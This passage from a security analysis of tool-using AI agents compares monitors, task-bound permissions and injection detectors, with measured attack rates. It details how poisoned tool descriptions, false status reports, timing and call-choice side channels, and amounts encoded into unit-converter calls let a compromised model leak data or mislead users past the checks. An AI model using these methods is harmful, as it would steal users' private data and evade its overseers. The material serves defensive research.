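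Automatically refusing everything after the first request cut the rate of severe effects to 17.3 percent. Review helped more behind the strictest monitor, where it lowered the share of episodes with any unauthorised effect from 23.1 to 8.7 percent. But the simulated reviewer can recognise a false report, and a real one would have to know the correct figures to do the same. The study did not test human reviewers.

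### Measurements with two real models

The researchers then ran the same tasks with two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each defence faced 156 attack episodes per model. One alternative to a monitor was to mark untrusted text as such and have the same model check it for attacks.

| Defence | 1.5B model: attack proposed | 1.5B model: attack executed | 7B model: attack proposed | 7B model: attack executed |
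|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 86% | 86% |
| Tool allowlist | 63% | 42% | 88% | 67% |
| Task-bound capabilities and data-flow rule | 64% | 1.3% | 84% | 7.7% |
| Marked text and a detector | 12% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Both of the last two | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every attack that passed the strictest monitor came from one task, in which the attacker wanted a permitted status report to describe a pressure reading as normal. The 156 episodes were spread evenly over 13 tasks, and the 7B model wrote the false report in all 12 episodes of this one, so the monitor gave that task no protection. The smaller model's true attack success rate may be higher than the measured 1.3 percent, because the judging program counted a report as false only if it contained the attacker's exact phrase.

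The detector beat the monitor on the larger model because it could stop the false report before the model acted on it. On the smaller model, the monitor did better. The detector also reduced the share of harmless tasks the smaller model completed, from 50 percent with no defence to 37 percent. With the monitor, which blocked many of the model's own unauthorised mistakes, the share rose to 71 percent.

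These results contradict the simulation's assumption that detectors weaken as an attacker keeps trying, until every attack succeeds. The larger model's detector showed no sign of this. However, the real attacks were fixed texts that nobody had adapted to the detector, so the experiment doesn't show how it would fare against an attacker who did. Both models are also far weaker than those in current agents. But the monitor's rules don't depend on the model, so the kind of attack it can't stop is the same for other models.

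### False reports and misleading answers

A permission can restrict which file the agent writes and what format the contents take, but it cannot ensure that the contents are true. Narrower permissions can still limit how much the model can falsify. If a status report needs a pressure reading, the host can copy the number directly from the instrument and let the model write only the commentary, though the commentary could still call a dangerous reading normal. A model cannot summarise or interpret something without some freedom to choose its words, so the risk of a false summary remains.

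An attacker can also target the user. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives the example of a PDF with a hidden line that tells the reader to forward the file to an outside finance address. If an assistant repeats the line in its summary, the user may take it for part of the document and forward the file. The assistant never calls the mail tool, so a monitor has no tool call to refuse.

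In Suresh and Gao's tests of *AgentCap*, one of the three groups of attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o consisted of attacks whose only goal was to get a particular text into the agent's reply. No check on tool calls can prevent this. Mellafe Zuvic likewise warns that ScopeGate does not make a model's written answers safe.

Tallam and Miller propose scanning each reply for suspicious addresses and instructions before the user sees it. That could catch the line about forwarding the file, but a scanner, like any filter for descriptions, has nothing to recognise in a plausible false statement. Restricting permissions cannot remove this harm, because an assistant has to be able to answer its user.

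### Harmful arguments in permitted calls

The other two groups of failures in *AgentCap* involve arguments. In one, the attacker chose the value of an argument that the policy did not protect, such as the payment amount in the banking policy. In the other, the policy protected the argument, but the attacker's value arrived through a data field that nobody had labelled as untrusted.

Suresh and Gao describe both as gaps in the policy, since the software enforced the rules it had. Narrower permissions could therefore prevent these harms, but the policy's author would have to protect the argument or label the field that the policy missed. The researchers suggest that their policy checker could be extended to find such gaps.

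No attack succeeded against GPT-5.4 under the same policies, probably because GPT-5.4 didn't propose the calls that would have exploited the gaps, not because the gaps had closed. A compromised model would propose those calls, so the results with the weaker GPT-4o are more informative for judging the policies alone.

Free text is harder to restrict than an amount or an account number. The host can block a phishing link in a permitted email by allowing only links that the user supplied, but the attacker could then replace the link with a telephone number or a request to reply with a password. A fixed message with a few blanks would prevent all of these, but it is useless for a task such as answering a customer's complaint.

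### Permitted steps that leak data together

An agent that can read private notes and send messages can leak a note by combining the two actions, even though each is often harmless alone. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (Ahmed and Abbas, 2026) records three such transfers in an experiment with poisoned descriptions. In each, an agent read an internal note, as its task required, then wrote the note's exact text to an outbox, which the task did not call for. The attacker's instruction was in the tools' descriptions in two cases and in a summary of what the tools could do in the third. When the same requests came with clean text, the agent performed only the authorised steps.

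These three examples are verified, but they do not establish a rate. All came from Qwen2.5-7B, one of four small models tested, and 84 of the 180 distinct requests produced output that the researchers could not interpret. The study's original claim was larger, but its scoring program could count a run as a successful attack only if the description was poisoned. Ahmed and Abbas therefore rescored every run by what the agent had done, and found that 58 of the 70 runs first labelled as attacks or attempted attacks were ordinary completed tasks.

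A policy limited to the task would have blocked all three transfers, because none of the tasks needed the outbox. Transfers are harder to prevent when a task needs both read and write access. Bouras and colleagues state that CapScope does not protect confidentiality, because an agent with permission to read one file and write another can copy data between them.

*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* proposes a rule for every pair of tools:

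ρ(first tool, next tool) ∈ {allow, deny, audit}

The framework's example of a dangerous pair is reading a file and then sending an email. Denying this pair would stop the task in the running example, and so would a strict reading of Meta's Rule of Two. A confidentiality label would not necessarily stop it. The framework has not been implemented, and it lists the security of combined tools as an open problem.

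The tools needed for such chains are common. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) divides them into tools that bring in an attacker's text, tools that collect private data and tools that send data out. The study found that 27.2 percent of MCP servers offered at least one tool that an attacker could exploit for one of these steps. To leak data, the attacker still needs the other steps and a model that will carry them out.

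### Side channels

A compromised model can also reveal a secret without putting it in any tool argument. Tallam and Miller describe an agent that reads a secret number and fetches a harmless web page that many times, so anyone who can read the page's access log learns the number. An error or delay that occurs only when a secret meets some condition can also reveal one bit.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that most information-flow systems tolerate a leak of at least one bit per run, for example through whether a program finishes. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values and fits in 14 bits (2¹⁴ = 16,384), so an attacker who learns one bit per run could have the code after 14 runs.

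An agent that makes many calls can leak faster. If an outsider can see which of k permitted actions the model takes, and the model chooses n times, it can convey up to

n × log₂ k bits

An agent that can choose among four permitted pages can leak the code in seven fetches. Limiting the number of calls reduces n, and removing unnecessary options reduces k. The leak through these choices falls to zero only if the sequence of calls doesn't depend on the secret, but many tasks require the agent to decide its next step from what it has read. Mellafe Zuvic left timing and other side channels for future work, and none of the tests described here measured how much an attacker could extract from a real agent this way.

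### Data passed to the attacker's own tool

An attacker who supplies a tool that the task uses does not need a second tool to send data out. *MalTool* (2026) describes tool code that forwards its arguments to the attacker. The attacker then only has to persuade the model to put valuable information into those arguments.

In *ContextLeak*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write tool names and descriptions that lead an agent to call the tool and pass it the text an attacker wants. During training, a candidate scored zero if the test agent ignored the tool, and between one and two if the agent called it, depending on how closely the arguments matched the attacker's target text. The resulting descriptions presented the tool as a standard first step and full information as necessary for accurate results.

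The attack worked on models it had not been trained on. When the target was the user's request, GPT-5.1 chose the malicious tool for 71 percent of simulated users and passed on text almost identical to the request. Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the malicious tool from a set of 20 in 22 of 100 cases, and in those cases it usually passed on most of the earlier conversation. Four detectors missed 97 to 100 percent of the malicious tools because the tools' descriptions contained no obvious instruction to do anything wrong.

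An agent can disclose too much even without an attacker. In *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), models had to write a tool call for an ordinary product offer, and a policy barred them from including four personal attributes in it. In the 60 sessions with a leak, the models copied 195 protected values into the call's arguments, an average of 3.25 of the four attributes per session.

A permission that names only the tool would allow all of these calls. The host could check the arguments for private data, but Jia and colleagues point out that tools often need such data to do their job. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) describes a restaurant-booking tool that asks for health information on the pretext of preventing allergic reactions. A restaurant may well need to know about a nut allergy, but it doesn't need a medical history, so the host could replace the free-text field with a short list of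 allergies.

Another option is to keep private data away from the model that fills in the arguments. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested a design in which the model that read a web page never had access to the secret the attacker wanted. The secret still leaked through the planner in 1 of 100 cases. Neither approach helps when the tool's job is to process the private data, as when a user has a stranger's tool translate a contract, because the stranger then receives the contract.

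### What the stranger gets from the unit converter

If the host enforces the permission table for the unit converter, even a fully compromised model can't write to the archive address, open the password file or pass the text of notes.txt to the converter as a unit name. It can still send the converter the contents of notes.txt by encoding them as numbers.

The table accepts any finite number as an amount. At eight bits per character, a whole number below 2⁴⁸ can hold six characters. The model could send a 600-character note in 100 conversions, each of which satisfies the policy, and the stranger could decode the numbers on the server. The user would see only an unusually long list of conversions.

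Narrower permissions can prevent this. The host could accept only the pairs of amounts and units that appear in notes.txt, and each pair only once. The model could still encode data in the order of the conversions. Ten different quantities have 3,628,800 possible orders, which can carry just under 22 bits, or not quite three characters. If ordinary software sends every quantity in the order of the file, the model has no choices left that could encode data.

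Using someone else's converter would still let the stranger learn the quantities. That may not matter for a recipe, but it could for a list of drug doses or a factory's orders. The only way to avoid it is to run the converter locally, in a sandbox without network access, or to use a different one.

Ana may still receive false figures. A compromised model can change the converter's results when it writes the message. The host can prevent this by copying the results into a fixed template, which would also keep out misleading instructions and links. But the converter can return a wrong result, and the host would copy that too unless it could check the result independently. For ounces and grams, the check is one multiplication by 28.35, but a host that can do this doesn't need the stranger's tool. For exchange rates or drug interactions, the host would need a second source that the attacker doesn't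 control.

| Remaining harm | Narrower rule | What the rule leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The converter receives all of notes.txt, encoded as amounts | Software sends only the quantities in the file, once each and in order | The converter receives the quantities |
| The model changes the figures in the mail to Ana | The host copies the converter's results into the mail | The converter can return false figures |
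| The mail contains a misleading request or link | The host uses a fixed text | The figures can still mislead Ana |
| The model tells the user that the mail contained something else | The host shows the user the mail it sent | The user may not notice an error in it |

Each of these rules takes a decision away from the model. With all of them in place, ordinary software reads the quantities, calls the converter and fills in the message, and the model does little more than recognise what the user asked for. This is practical for tasks the operator expects often, but someone has to write the software beforehand, and a general-purpose assistant is useful largely because it can handle requests that nobody has written software for.
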